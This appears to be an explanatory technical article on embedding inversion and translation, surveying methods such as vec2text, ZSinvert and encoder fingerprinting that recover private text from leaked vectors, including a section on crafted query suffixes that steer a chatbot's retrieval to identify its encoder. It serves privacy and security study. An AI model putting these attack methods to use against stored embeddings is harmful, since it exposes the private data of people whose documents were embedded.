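# Translating and inverting text embeddings: what shared vectors reveal

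## Embeddings, where they are kept, and what an attacker may know

A text embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists. Search tools, chatbots and recommendation systems use embeddings to find related material, because comparing two embeddings is quick and works even when the texts have no words in common. Companies store embeddings in bulk and pass them to outside services, often assuming that nobody can read them. Researchers test that assumption through embedding inversion, which means trying to recover a text, exactly or roughly, from its embedding. Embedding translation takes embeddings from one model and estimates what a different model would have produced for the same texts, which lets people use tools built for a familiar model on embeddings of unknown origin.

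### What an encoder computes

An encoder is the model that turns a text into an embedding. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) uses a common method. The network computes one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and the average of those vectors, scaled to length 1, is the embedding. An embedding therefore contains as many numbers for a four-word query as for a long paragraph. GTR-base, an encoder that recurs in the inversion experiments, produces 768 numbers, and a newer encoder returns 3,072 by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Embedding 2*. For a text of four tokens, a sample response in Google Cloud's *Text embeddings API* begins 0.0058, 0.0118, 0.0322, −0.0318, −0.0554, and nobody could guess the text by looking at the numbers.

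The numbers are useful because of how developers train encoders. They adjust the network until related texts, such as a question and the passage that answers it, land close together. The usual yardstick of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

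Suppose an imaginary encoder A gives only two numbers per text. It maps "The dog is asleep" to (3, 4), "The puppy is napping" to (4, 3) and "Interest rates rose" to (4, −3). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine between the two dog sentences is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine between the sleeping dog and the interest rates is (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0. Doubling every number in a vector would change neither result, because the cosine depends only on direction.

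### Vector databases and retrieval-augmented generation

A vector database, such as Pinecone, Weaviate or Chroma, stores embeddings and finds the ones nearest to a query. Much of the demand for these databases comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents retrieved for that question. The owner of the documents cuts them into chunks, runs each chunk through an encoder and stores the vectors. When a question arrives, the same encoder embeds it, the database finds the nearest stored vectors, and the system copies the matching chunks into the language model's prompt.

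The search step doesn't need the text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes hosted services in which the data owner sends only embeddings to an outside company. The company's server returns the index number of the best match, and the owner looks up the document locally.

The code editor Cursor works much like this. Cursor's *安全* (the Chinese version of its security page) explains that its server splits a customer's files into chunks, embeds them and stores the vectors with a hosted database called Turbopuffer. Each vector is stored with a scrambled file path and a range of line numbers. A search returns the path and line numbers, and the customer's machine reads the code from disk and sends the chunk back to the server to help answer the question. For customers in privacy mode, neither Cursor's servers nor Turbopuffer store any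 readable code. They do store the vectors, and Cursor caches another copy on Amazon's cloud.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, point out that vectors also exist outside the database, as copies in memory and in traffic between the parts of a larger system. Chen and colleagues outline three ways an attacker could get vectors: a user extracts large numbers of them through an API, an intruder listens in on the channel between an AI agent and its database, or an insider misconfigures the database and leaves it open.

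### Why vectors from two encoders do not match

An embedding space is the set of vectors that one encoder produces, in that encoder's own coordinates. A second imaginary encoder, B, illustrates the difficulty because its vectors are encoder A's vectors rotated by 90 degrees.

| Text | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is asleep | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| The puppy is napping | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) |
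| Interest rates rose | (4, −3) | (3, 4) |

Similarities within B are the same as within A, still 0.96 for the two dogs and 0 for the sleeping dog and the interest rates. But similarities between a vector in A and a vector in B are meaningless. The sleeping dog's vectors in A and B have a cosine of 0, while its vector in A is identical to the vector for the interest rates in B.

Real encoders behave in a similar way. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) embedded the same texts with two encoders, GTR and GTE, which are based on the language models T5 and BERT respectively. The two vectors for one text had an average cosine of 0.04. When 8,192 GTE vectors were ranked by their closeness to a GTR vector, the one for the same text came about 4,081st on average, which is where chance would put it. If two encoders produce lists of different lengths,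 the cosine is undefined. Because of this incompatibility, customers who move from Google's older encoder to the newer one must embed their whole collection again, according to *What is Gemini Embedding 2*, a guide from the software vendor Apidog.

Encoders that share a backbone can be an exception. GTE, E5 and Stella all started from BERT. Jha and colleagues compared the three encoders' vectors for the same text without translating them and measured average cosines of 0.38 to 0.68. The true counterpart was the nearest vector almost every time. An obscure encoder may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who has a close relative of it, since the attacker may need to do very little translation.

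Unrelated encoders share a pattern of similarities within each space. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) gives the example of "I love your dog" and "I love my cat". How similar these sentences are depends on what they mean, so two good encoders should rate their similarity roughly the same, even though the encoders' coordinates have nothing in common. In the toy table the agreement is perfect because B is only A turned round. Between real encoders it is approximate, and methods that translate vectors without matching texts depend on how close it is.

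### The belief that vectors are safe to expose

Elaasar and Lopes report that people who deploy embeddings often implicitly assume they are "privacy-preserving by construction". On this view, the vector keeps the meaning of a text but drops the wording, so nobody can rebuild the text. Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, write that database platforms claim that storing embeddings is safe and encourage customers to upload private data.

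Cursor's makers take a more careful position. Willison (2025) quotes the English version of their security page, where they acknowledge that academics have reversed embeddings in some cases but argue that an attack would be "somewhat difficult to do here", since current methods need access to the model and work on short strings. They also concede that someone who broke into the database could learn things about customers' code. The Chinese version of the page still carried the same note in April 2026.

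Elaasar and Lopes report the view that the text is gone, whereas Cursor's makers allow that it may still be there and rely on the attacker lacking the means to extract it. Nothing in an encoder's training supports the idea that the text is gone. *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale* (Hussain, 2026), a post from a company that sells AI software to lawyers, contrasts embeddings with cryptographic hashes, which specialists designed to be irreversible and have scrutinised for decades. Developers build embeddings to preserve as much of a text's structure as they can. This contrast shifts the burden of proof to those who say the text is gone, but it does not settle how much anyone can recover, which depends heavily on what the attacker knows.

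### A ladder of attacker knowledge

In every case below the attacker already holds the vectors. What changes is the help that comes with them, from most to least.

(a) The attacker knows the encoder and can query it. This is common because anyone with an account can send text to a commercial encoder and get vectors back. The attacker can then produce training examples at will. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million 70-token documents at $35 in 2023 prices. The attacker can also check a guess by embedding it. If its cosine with the stolen vector is exactly 1, the guess is almost certainly the original, since two texts very rarely share a vector. Vec2text, from Morris and colleagues, is the method for this case.

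(b) The attacker cannot identify or query the encoder but has some vectors together with their texts. Such pairs could come from a breach that exposes a small number of documents along with their embeddings, the case Huang and colleagues have in mind. Their method, TEIA, used 8,000 pairs in its main experiments. ALGEN, the method of Chen and colleagues, used between one and 1,000. Chen and colleagues fit their map to vectors whose texts they have, so *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) is wrong to list ALGEN among the attacks that need only leaked vectors.

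(c) The attacker has only the vectors and a guess at their language and subject. Jha and colleagues consider an attacker who has a stolen database of vectors but can neither identify nor query the encoder that produced them. The attacker knows that the vectors represent text, and in which language, and has a different encoder and a separate collection of texts. The methods for this case are vec2vec, from Jha and colleagues, and Dar's mini-vec2vec. The guess at the subject matters because both methods work by matching the overall shape of the two sets of vectors. In the main experiments on each method, the two sets came from a single collection, but no text appeared in both.

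Raelijohn and colleagues show that the documents a search system returns can be enough to identify its encoder from a list of candidates. An attacker who does this and can query the encoder moves from the lowest level of knowledge to the highest. Cursor's reassurance covers only attacks that need access to the model, not those that use a few leaked pairs or vectors alone.

### How researchers measure success

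Translation and text recovery need separate measures. To score a translation, researchers embed a set of test texts with both encoders, translate the source vectors, and rank all the target vectors by their cosine similarity to each translation. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations whose true counterpart ranks first. Mean rank is the counterpart's average position in the list, so 1 is perfect and about half the size of the list is chance. Both measures depend on the number of candidates, because finding the right vector among 8,192 is harder than among 800.

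Researchers also report the average cosine between a translation and its true counterpart, but this figure can be very misleading. When Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with a standard matching technique from GTR to E5, both reached an average cosine of 0.83, yet vec2vec had a top-1 accuracy of 0.84 and the matching technique had 0.00. This can happen when the vectors in a space all lie in roughly the same direction, because a point in the middle is close to all of them and so doesn't help identify the right one. Mean rank can also mislead, because a few bad misses can dominate it. From GTE to E5, vec2vec ranked the right vector first 99% of the time, but its mean rank was 5.19, worse than its 2.88 from GTR to E5, where it missed far more often.

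The strictest measure of recovered text is exact match, the percentage of reconstructions identical to the original. Definitions vary slightly. For example, Elaasar and Lopes ignore differences in capitalization and spaces at the start or end of the text.

ROUGE-L gives credit for partial success. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and combines the sequence's share of the original with its share of the reconstruction. Suppose the original is "the patient was given insulin on Monday" and the reconstruction is "the patient received insulin on Friday". Four words match in order (the, patient, insulin, on), out of seven in the original and six in the reconstruction, so the score is 2 × 4 / (7 + 6), or about 0.62. The reconstruction has the right drug but the wrong day, and the score counts every word equally, however important it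 is. Some researchers multiply the score by 100. On that scale, Chen and colleagues got about 7 from random vectors, so a score has to be higher than that to be meaningful.

A reconstruction can also reveal a secret while sharing hardly any words with the original, so some researchers ask a language model to judge. Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the relevance of each reconstruction to its original from 0 to 1. Jha and colleagues showed GPT-4o an original email and its reconstruction and asked whether the reconstruction leaked any information about the original, yes or no. This criterion is lenient, since a correct company name could be enough for a yes. The test used 50 emails, so each verdict changes the result by two percentage points.

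## Recovering text when the encoder is known

An attacker who knows the encoder can embed any text and compare the result with a stolen vector. Most inversion research assumes this access. In 2020 the available methods returned an unordered list of words, and by 2023 researchers could reconstruct many short texts down to the punctuation. Inversion is limited first by how much of the text the vector contains.

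### How much text fits in a vector

Jack Morris, who led the work on vec2text, starts from a count of bits in The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*. GTR-base returns 768 numbers. At 32 bits per number, one embedding takes up

768 × 32 = 24,576 bits.

A text of 32 tokens is about 25 words long. If each token comes from a vocabulary of 32,000, it takes log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits to specify one token, and the whole text takes

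32 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 480 bits.

The vector can therefore hold about fifty times as much information as a 32-token text requires. Ordinary English requires even less, because most strings of 32 tokens are gibberish. By the same count, the vector can hold at most about 1,640 tokens, or somewhat more of ordinary English. Some encoders accept documents of several thousand tokens, so, as Morris points out, perfect recovery must become impossible beyond some length.

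An embedding can have enough capacity to store a text without actually storing it. An encoder that returned the same 768 numbers for every input, for example, would reveal nothing about the text. A layer of a neural network can preserve or lose information about its input but cannot add any. One common kind of layer loses information by replacing every negative number with zero, and averaging the token vectors at the end loses more. Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, argue that because of this averaging, different texts can share an embedding, which rules out a perfect inverse. If an encoder gave "Alice likes Bob" and "Bob likes Alice" the same vector, no attacker could tell from the vector which one the owner had embedded.

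In an encoder like GTR, a token's vector depends on its position and its neighbours, so the two sentences about Alice and Bob will normally have different averages. Morris reports that his team never saw two texts with the same embedding. Their first attempts at inversion produced wrong texts whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the target, close to 1 but still distinguishable from it. The experiments covered short texts, so they don't rule out two long documents having the same embedding.

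When a vector identifies one text, the attacker still has to find it. There are about 10¹⁴⁴ possible texts of 32 tokens. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) dismiss trying them all as infeasible because the number grows exponentially with length. Inversion methods instead train a model to make good guesses, use the encoder to steer a search, or do both.

### From word lists to sentences

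Song and Raghunathan embedded a large collection of texts and trained a network to predict, from a vector alone, which words were in the text. They also developed a version for attackers who have the encoder's weights. Their attacks recovered 50% to 70% of the words, but not their order. Song and Raghunathan left recovering exact sequences as an open problem.

Those percentages may overstate what an attacker would learn. When Li and colleagues tried the word-prediction approach on five newer encoders, it returned mostly words such as "the" and "to" and found fewer than 3% of the named entities, such as people and places. Their method, GEIA, generates a sentence instead. They gave GPT-2, a small language model, the embedding in place of its first token and trained it to generate the original text one token at a time. GEIA recovered about 40% of the named entities in casual conversations and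 15% in text based on Wikipedia. For a question about the population of Fresno in 2010, it missed the city's name in seven of ten attempts, though most attempts were still questions about a city's population in that year.

A language model can produce a plausible sentence without the embedding, so Li and colleagues also measured how well GPT-2 could predict each sentence from its first word and the preceding conversation alone. GPT-2 scored 22 on ROUGE-L, while GEIA scored 56 to 65, so most of GEIA's match with the original text came from the embedding.

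### How vec2text works

Morris and colleagues trained a GPT-2 decoder of this kind on GTR embeddings, and it never reproduced a text exactly. Their improvement, vec2text, makes use of the attacker's ability to test a guess. If e is the stolen embedding and φ is the encoder, the aim is to find the text

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e),

that is, the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one. The method has four steps:

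1. A first model turns the stolen embedding into a guess. A small network expands the 768 numbers into 16 vectors that can stand in for tokens, and the language model T5 generates a text from them.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the encoder that produced the stolen embedding.
3. The attacker subtracts the guess's embedding from the stolen one. The difference indicates how far off the guess is, and in what direction.
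4. A second model, the corrector, takes in both embeddings, their difference and the words of the guess, and generates a new text. The attacker then goes back to step 2.

Morris and colleagues trained the first model on five million Wikipedia passages of up to 32 tokens. They then ran that model on the same passages and trained the corrector to turn each wrong guess into the original text. The corrector learns to make a single correction, but an attacker can run it as many times as needed.

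One of their examples is a sentence about the artist Nabo Gass. The table shows how its details changed from round to round, starting with the first guess in round 1.

| Version | Cosine with target | Birth date | Birthplace | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| Round 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist |
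| Round 2 | 0.99 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist |
| Round 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |
| Round 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist |

The text from round 3 lacks only a comma, and the cosine still registers the difference.

A single chain of corrections can get stuck, so vec2text can also correct several candidates in parallel. With a width of eight, it generates eight corrections for each of eight texts, embeds all 64 and keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to the target. The next table gives results for GTR embeddings of 32-token Wikipedia passages. BLEU measures how many of the reconstruction's words and short phrases also occur in the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

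| Procedure | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| First guess only | 31.9 | 0% |
| 1 correction | 50.7 | 0% |
| 20 corrections | 83.9 | 40.2% |
| 50 corrections | 85.4 | 40.6% |
| 50 corrections with several candidates | 97.3 | 92.0% |

The 92% exact-match rate usually quoted for vec2text depends on an extensive search and on access to the encoder. Morris and colleagues trained a version of the corrector that never saw the embedding of its own guess. After 50 rounds, it recovered only 4.2% of the texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal version in the same test. The quality of the first guess hardly matters. After 20 rounds of correction, starting from random tokens gave 50.0% exact matches, about the same as starting from the first model's guess.

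Morris and colleagues also tried vec2text on 32-token hospital notes, which are very different from Wikipedia. Other researchers had replaced the patients' details in these notes with invented names. Vec2text recovered 26% of the notes exactly and 89% of the full names. Some names came back slightly wrong, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". It did well on generic words such as "arrived" and worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic". An attacker could therefore often learn whom a note was about, but couldn't rely on the clinical details.

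### Longer texts, unfamiliar texts and a rerun

Recovery gets much harder as texts get longer. For OpenAI's older encoder, text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of web passages exactly at 32 tokens, but only 8.0% at about 81 tokens. A longer text offers more chances for a mistake, but if each token had stayed as easy to recover, about 28% of the longer passages would have been recovered exactly. Individual tokens therefore seem to get harder to recover too, although the comparison is rough because the team used a separate model for each length. The reconstructions still contained most of the content at 81 tokens, scoring 84 out of 100 on token F1, which measures how well two sets of tokens overlap regardless of order.

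In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis et al. (2025) reran the main vec2text experiments by Morris and colleagues. They recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR embeddings, slightly more than the original 92%, and 8.1% from ada-002 embeddings at 81 tokens. They used the models that Morris and colleagues had released, so the results confirm the original measurements but don't test whether training vec2text from scratch would work as well.

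The table compares the two teams' BLEU scores for ada-002 on several public collections. The model was trained only on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages.

| Collection | Average tokens | Morris and colleagues | Seputis and Langerak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M tweets | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-FEVER | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
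| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| TREC-News | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Scores in both columns fall steeply as texts get longer. The effect of unfamiliar text is less certain. MS MARCO and Climate-FEVER passages are about equally long, but the unfamiliar collection scored 15 points lower in the original results and only three points lower in the rerun. Seputis and Langerak suspect that the original team used other versions of the model for some collections. The original samples were also small, some with as few as 90 texts.

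The rerun differed most from the original results on ada-002 at 32 tokens, where it found 4.8% exact matches instead of 60.9%. Morris and colleagues had used a model trained for that length but released only the 128-token model, which the rerun used. An attacker may therefore need a model suited to the length of the stolen texts. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 128-token model did extremely well on Quora questions, which are even shorter. It may have done better on those because they are complete, whereas the 32-token passages break off mid-sentence.

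Seputis and Langerak also tested passwords from a real leak, which have little meaning for an encoder to capture. From ada-002 embeddings, vec2text recovered 36% of the easy passwords (such as "josue12"), 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. It recovered none from GTR embeddings, and the researchers could not explain why. The ada-002 results suggest that an embedding can preserve a text's wording as well as its meaning, since a password contains little besides its spelling.

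None of these experiments tested inputs longer than 128 tokens. Documents in a vector database are often longer, and the trend suggests that exact recovery would be rare for them. Their length gives some protection to the wording but less to the content, because even the TREC-News texts, the longest in the table, scored 51.5 on token F1 in the original experiments.

### Inversion without training a model for each encoder

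A vec2text attacker has to train new models for every encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, a three-stage method that avoids this. "Zero-shot" means that it works on an encoder for which nobody has trained an inversion model.

In the first stage, the attacker prompts an ordinary language model with "tell me a story" and takes the 30 most likely first tokens. The attacker embeds each one and ranks them by cosine similarity to the stolen vector. The attacker then uses the model to generate 30 continuations of each, keeps the 30 best of the resulting 900, and repeats the process until the text reaches its full length. The language model keeps the text more or less readable, and the stolen vector determines its subject.

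The second stage repeats the search with a different prompt, for a sentence similar to the best one found so far, so the search concentrates on paraphrases of that sentence.

The third stage addresses a weakness of the search. Two sentences can have very similar embeddings but use different words. A correction model takes the candidates found so far and predicts the original text. Zhang and colleagues trained it on candidates for only 400 documents, all embedded with one encoder, Contriever. Training took ten minutes on one graphics processor. Because the correction model uses only text, not vectors, an attacker can use it with any encoder. Its output becomes the starting point for another round of the second stage.

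The table shows token F1 scores for 32-token web passages after nine rounds. The last column comes from a separate test on emails from the energy company Enron.

| Encoder | F1 before correction | F1 after correction | Emails judged to leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 59.0 | 59.5 | 86% |
| GTR | 31.8 | 54.4 | 88% |
| GTE | 38.1 | 52.9 | 82% |
| GTE-Qwen | 23.0 | 50.4 | 92% |

The correction model improved results most for encoders absent from its training, which supports the claim that it works for any encoder. ZSinvert's reconstructions are much less precise than those of vec2text, which reached a token F1 of 99 for GTR at the same length, though that score was measured on Wikipedia passages. But they often preserve important details. For a passage about the cost of removing a tree, ZSinvert recovered the height of 45 feet and the price of $450.

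For the Enron emails, Zhang and colleagues skipped the correction model and had GPT-4 judge leakage with the same lenient yes-or-no question as Jha and colleagues. In one email, the writer was printing something connected with St. Lucie County and was excited about a picture making money. The garbled reconstruction, "Congratulations St Lucie printing. yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!", still reveals the place and the subject. GTE-Qwen had the highest leakage rate and the lowest word overlap, with an F1 of 21.6.

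Text length seems to matter less here than for vec2text. With Contriever, the F1 score was 52.4 at 16 tokens, 48.0 at 64 and 52.8 at 128. However, F1 may understate the difficulty of recovering long texts, because it ignores word order and two long English texts will share many common words by chance. The cosine similarity between the reconstruction's embedding and the target fell steadily as the texts got longer, from 0.81 to 0.73.

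Zhang and colleagues write that ZSinvert needs far fewer queries to the encoder than vec2text, but their settings suggest this is true only for small numbers of texts. Embedding 900 candidates per token takes about 28,000 queries for a 32-token search, and nine rounds require ten searches, or roughly 280,000 queries per text. Training vec2text takes at least five million queries, but after that each text takes only about 3,200 (50 rounds of 64 candidates). An attacker with more than a few dozen texts would therefore need fewer queries with vec2text. According to Raelijohn and colleagues, a newer method, Zero2Text, has a language model propose sentences, embeds them with the attacker's own encoder, and uses a linear map to estimate where the victim's encoder would put them. It keeps adjusting the map as it receives embeddings from the victim's encoder.

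The number of queries matters little if attackers can run the encoder on their own machines, as they can after translating stolen vectors into the space of an encoder they control. A translated vector is only approximately right, so there may be no text whose embedding matches it exactly. ZSinvert also suits such vectors because it only has to rank candidates by how close their embeddings are to the vector, and its correction model does not take the vector as input. The corrector in vec2text was trained on exact vectors and relies on small differences that translation errors could easily obscure.

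Tests with random noise support this. Zhang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the GTR embeddings, which lowers the cosine with the original vector to about 0.96. The F1 score fell only from 54.4 to 53.8. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack designed for noisy vectors, which is relevant to whether noise can protect the text. Translation errors can be much larger than this noise. Jha and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.83 when translating from GTR to E5, so the noise tests alone cannot show how much text a translated vector reveals.

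### Newer commercial encoders

Elaasar and Lopes tried vec2text on two commercial encoders newer than those in the original experiments, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They trained vec2text for each encoder on about 8.8 million web passages, then tested it on five categories of text, with 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

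| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
| General instructions | 11.1 | 18.5 | 24.5 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1 | 12.6 | 19.8 |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0 | 9.9 | 14.4 |
| Short code snippets | 6.0 | 7.0 | 9.8 |

The newer encoders were easier to invert than the old one in every category, so there is no evidence here that embeddings are becoming safer as encoders improve. Encoders with longer vectors (768 numbers for GTR, 1,024 for Mistral and 1,536 for OpenAI) also had more exact matches, but Elaasar and Lopes warn against concluding that length is the cause, since the encoders differ in many other ways. Testing this would require comparing shorter and longer vectors from a single encoder.

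The 47.4% figure for health-related texts comes from instructions to chatbots, not medical records. Elaasar and Lopes selected these texts from a public collection by searching for words such as "symptom" and "vaccine". Many such requests follow a pattern like "What are the symptoms of...", which a model may be able to fill in with little help from the vector. The experiment included no test without embeddings like the one Li and colleagues ran, so it is unclear how much this contributed to the figure. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) describes a more direct check, which compares the probability the attacker's model assigns to the hidden words with and without the vector.

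The results for code are poor by every measure that Elaasar and Lopes used. In one example, which was too short to be in the test set, the attack reconstructed a function that adds two numbers as text with the word "return" twice and no addition. They suggest that the cause could be punctuation or the model's unfamiliarity with code. If so, the weakness is in the attack, and a model trained on code might do better. The snippets were also at most 80 characters long, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger chunks of source code that a tool such as Cursor embeds.

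Training requires specialised but obtainable hardware. On five graphics processors, training both models took about 32 hours for GTR and just over 60 hours for each commercial encoder. The attacker has to train them only once per encoder. After training, Elaasar and Lopes needed about 55 minutes to invert 800 embeddings from OpenAI, or roughly four seconds each. ZSinvert takes about 90 seconds for a single web passage.

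Elaasar and Lopes trained each model only once and give no margins of error. With 800 texts per category, sampling error alone is about three percentage points either way for the 24.5% result, and retraining could shift the figures further. The differences between encoders on health-related texts are far too large to be sampling error, but some of the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance. They used only English texts and did not separately count how often names or numbers were recovered correctly, which often matters more to a victim than an exact match.

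The attack also used a fairly weak version of vec2text, with at most five corrections and a single candidate at each step. For ada-002 at 32 tokens, Morris and colleagues raised exact matches from 14.8% to 60.9% just by keeping several candidates during 50 rounds of correction. Elaasar and Lopes don't claim to have found an upper limit, and an attacker who searched longer would probably recover more.

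## Identifying an unknown encoder, or learning a map from a few examples

Vec2text and ZSinvert both need queries to the encoder that made the stolen vectors. An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can try to identify it, or can learn a map from its space into the space of an encoder they run. Identifying the encoder is better because a learned map adds translation error. For example, an attacker who discovers that the vectors came from text-embedding-3-small can train vec2text for it, as Elaasar and Lopes did.

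### Clues in the numbers

The length of a vector rules out many encoders. A vector of 1,024 numbers, for example, cannot have come from GTR-base, which returns 768. But many encoders return vectors of the same length. Xiao (2026), in *Identifying Embedding Models from Raw Numerical Values*, looked at more than 25 encoders, some of which accept an instruction such as "retrieval" or "classification" that changes the vector. Of the 68 combinations of encoder and instruction, 32 produced 1,024 numbers and 24 produced 768.

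Xiao, whose company Jina AI sells embedding models, then trained a small neural network to tell the 68 combinations apart. The network reads a vector as a string of digits, with each number rounded to four decimal places. Given one vector, it identified the right combination 87% of the time, compared with 1.5% for random guessing. It had the most trouble distinguishing different instructions to the same encoder, so its accuracy at identifying the encoder alone is probably higher. An attacker with a whole database could also classify thousands of vectors and take the most common answer.

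The network always outputs one of its 68 classes, even when the vector comes from an encoder that wasn't in its training data. An attacker who can query the predicted encoder can detect this mistake later by running an inversion search. With the right encoder, the search can reach a cosine very close to 1, but with the wrong one, its target vector has a different meaning in that encoder's space.

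### Clues in the search results

A search system can reveal its encoder to someone who never sees a vector. Raelijohn and colleagues assume that the system searches a public collection, such as Wikipedia, and returns the best k documents in no particular order. The attacker builds a copy of the collection with each candidate encoder, puts the same query to the real system and all the copies, and compares the results by their Jaccard index:

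J = (number of documents in both sets) / (number of documents in either set)

If the system returns documents 12, 40 and 77 and a candidate returns 12, 40 and 93, they share two of four distinct documents, so J = 2/4 = 0.5. Any J below 1 eliminates the candidate. The attacker keeps sending queries until one candidate remains.

Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open encoders on about 7,400 web passages, with a language model writing one question for each passage. At k = 3, 1,249 of the 7,433 questions could each separate all the encoders. A random question therefore has about a one-in-six chance of identifying the encoder by itself, and several weaker questions can do so together. At k = 5 the number rose to 4,547, because longer lists can differ in more ways. The researchers also wrote 33 odd queries by hand, including random letters, fragments such as "Short answer only" and questions about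 the system itself, and all 33 separated the encoders.

Many search systems add a reranker, a second model that reads the query alongside each of the first results and picks the best. With a reranker choosing from 25 documents, the number of useful questions at k = 3 rose from 1,249 to 1,860, although six of the 33 handwritten queries stopped working. Raelijohn and colleagues conclude that the attack still works with reranking, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because the count only measures how often wrong encoders were eliminated. They took each encoder in turn as the target and used only the other twelve, without a reranker, as candidates. A reranker could easily make the system's top three differ from the right encoder's own, and the attacker would then eliminate the right encoder too.

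A minimum similarity score hinders identification more effectively, but it also excludes some relevant passages, and how many depends on the encoder. The next table shows how many generated questions still distinguished all the encoders at k = 3, and what share of relevant passages three encoders could still find among their first 1,000 results.

| Minimum cosine | Useful questions | e5-large-v2 | GTR-base | LaBSE |
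|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 98% | 98% | 54% |
| 0.50 | 580 | 98% | 98% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 194 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 98% | 77% | 0.1% |

The handwritten queries all failed at 0.50 because nothing in the collection resembles them closely enough. With e5-large-v2, the threshold filters out almost nothing. At 0.75, the system still returned 999 of 1,000 documents on average, so a system that uses this encoder would get little protection from the threshold. Because the documents are public, an attacker can look for good questions offline, so even a few may be enough.

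The attack makes two large assumptions, that the attacker has the same documents and that the true encoder is among the candidates. The 13 candidates included no commercial encoder, and Raelijohn and colleagues did not study systems that split documents into chunks of a different size.

*The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) drops both assumptions. The attacker builds a small collection from the passages the system returns, and may answer that the encoder is unknown. The paper tests 53 encoders, of which the attacker had only 19. When the system returned its results in order, 20 ordinary queries were enough to classify every encoder correctly from the top two passages. Unordered results carry less information, so keeping all the queries on one topic helps. Twenty questions about Harry Potter bring up many of the same passages, and small differences between encoders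 determine which ones are returned. With five unordered passages per query, the attacker classified about 95% of the encoders correctly this way.

For chatbots that show only a written answer, Garra and colleagues took a question about George Washington and computed 30-token strings to append to it, each meant to move the question's vector towards Harry Potter in one encoder's space. They barred words related to Harry Potter so that the strings would have little effect on other encoders. About 90 of the top 100 passages were about Harry Potter on the intended encoder, compared with four on other encoders. The attacker only has to notice which string changes the subject of the answer. With 190 queries, ten for each candidate, this gave the right result for 49 of the 53 encoders.

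The 92.5% figure counts correct answers of "unknown", and because 34 of the 53 encoders were not on the attacker's list, always answering "unknown" would score 64%. The results are easier to interpret in a test on OpenWebUI, a widely used chatbot application, where the attack named 16 of the 19 listed encoders and rejected 28 of the 34 others with a reranker switched on. Reranking made little difference. The main obstacle was that the application rewrites a user's question before searching, which can damage the string.

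These attacks require querying a working search system. An attacker who has only a copied database must work from the stored vectors alone. Identifying the encoder also helps little if it is private, because the attacker still can't query it. In both situations, the attacker can instead learn a map from a few texts paired with their vectors.

### Fitting a map to paired data

Suppose the attacker has n stolen vectors together with their texts. They embed the same texts with their own encoder, the target encoder. The stolen vectors form the rows of a matrix S, and the attacker's vectors form the rows of a matrix T. The attacker wants a matrix W that turns each row of S into the matching row of T as nearly as possible, which means minimising the total squared error:

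Σᵢ ‖sᵢW − tᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives SᵀSW = SᵀT, so the least-squares solution is

W = (SᵀS)⁻¹SᵀT.

A computer can calculate W in one step, without training, even if the two encoders return lists of different lengths. But W can stretch and skew the space as well as turn it. If each encoder returns 768 numbers, W has 589,824 entries to determine.

The orthogonal Procrustes solution restricts W to rotations and reflections, which leave all lengths and angles unchanged. This suits encoders that rate the similarity of texts in nearly the same way. It relies on the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes, and a second rotation or reflection:

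SᵀT = UΣVᵀ.

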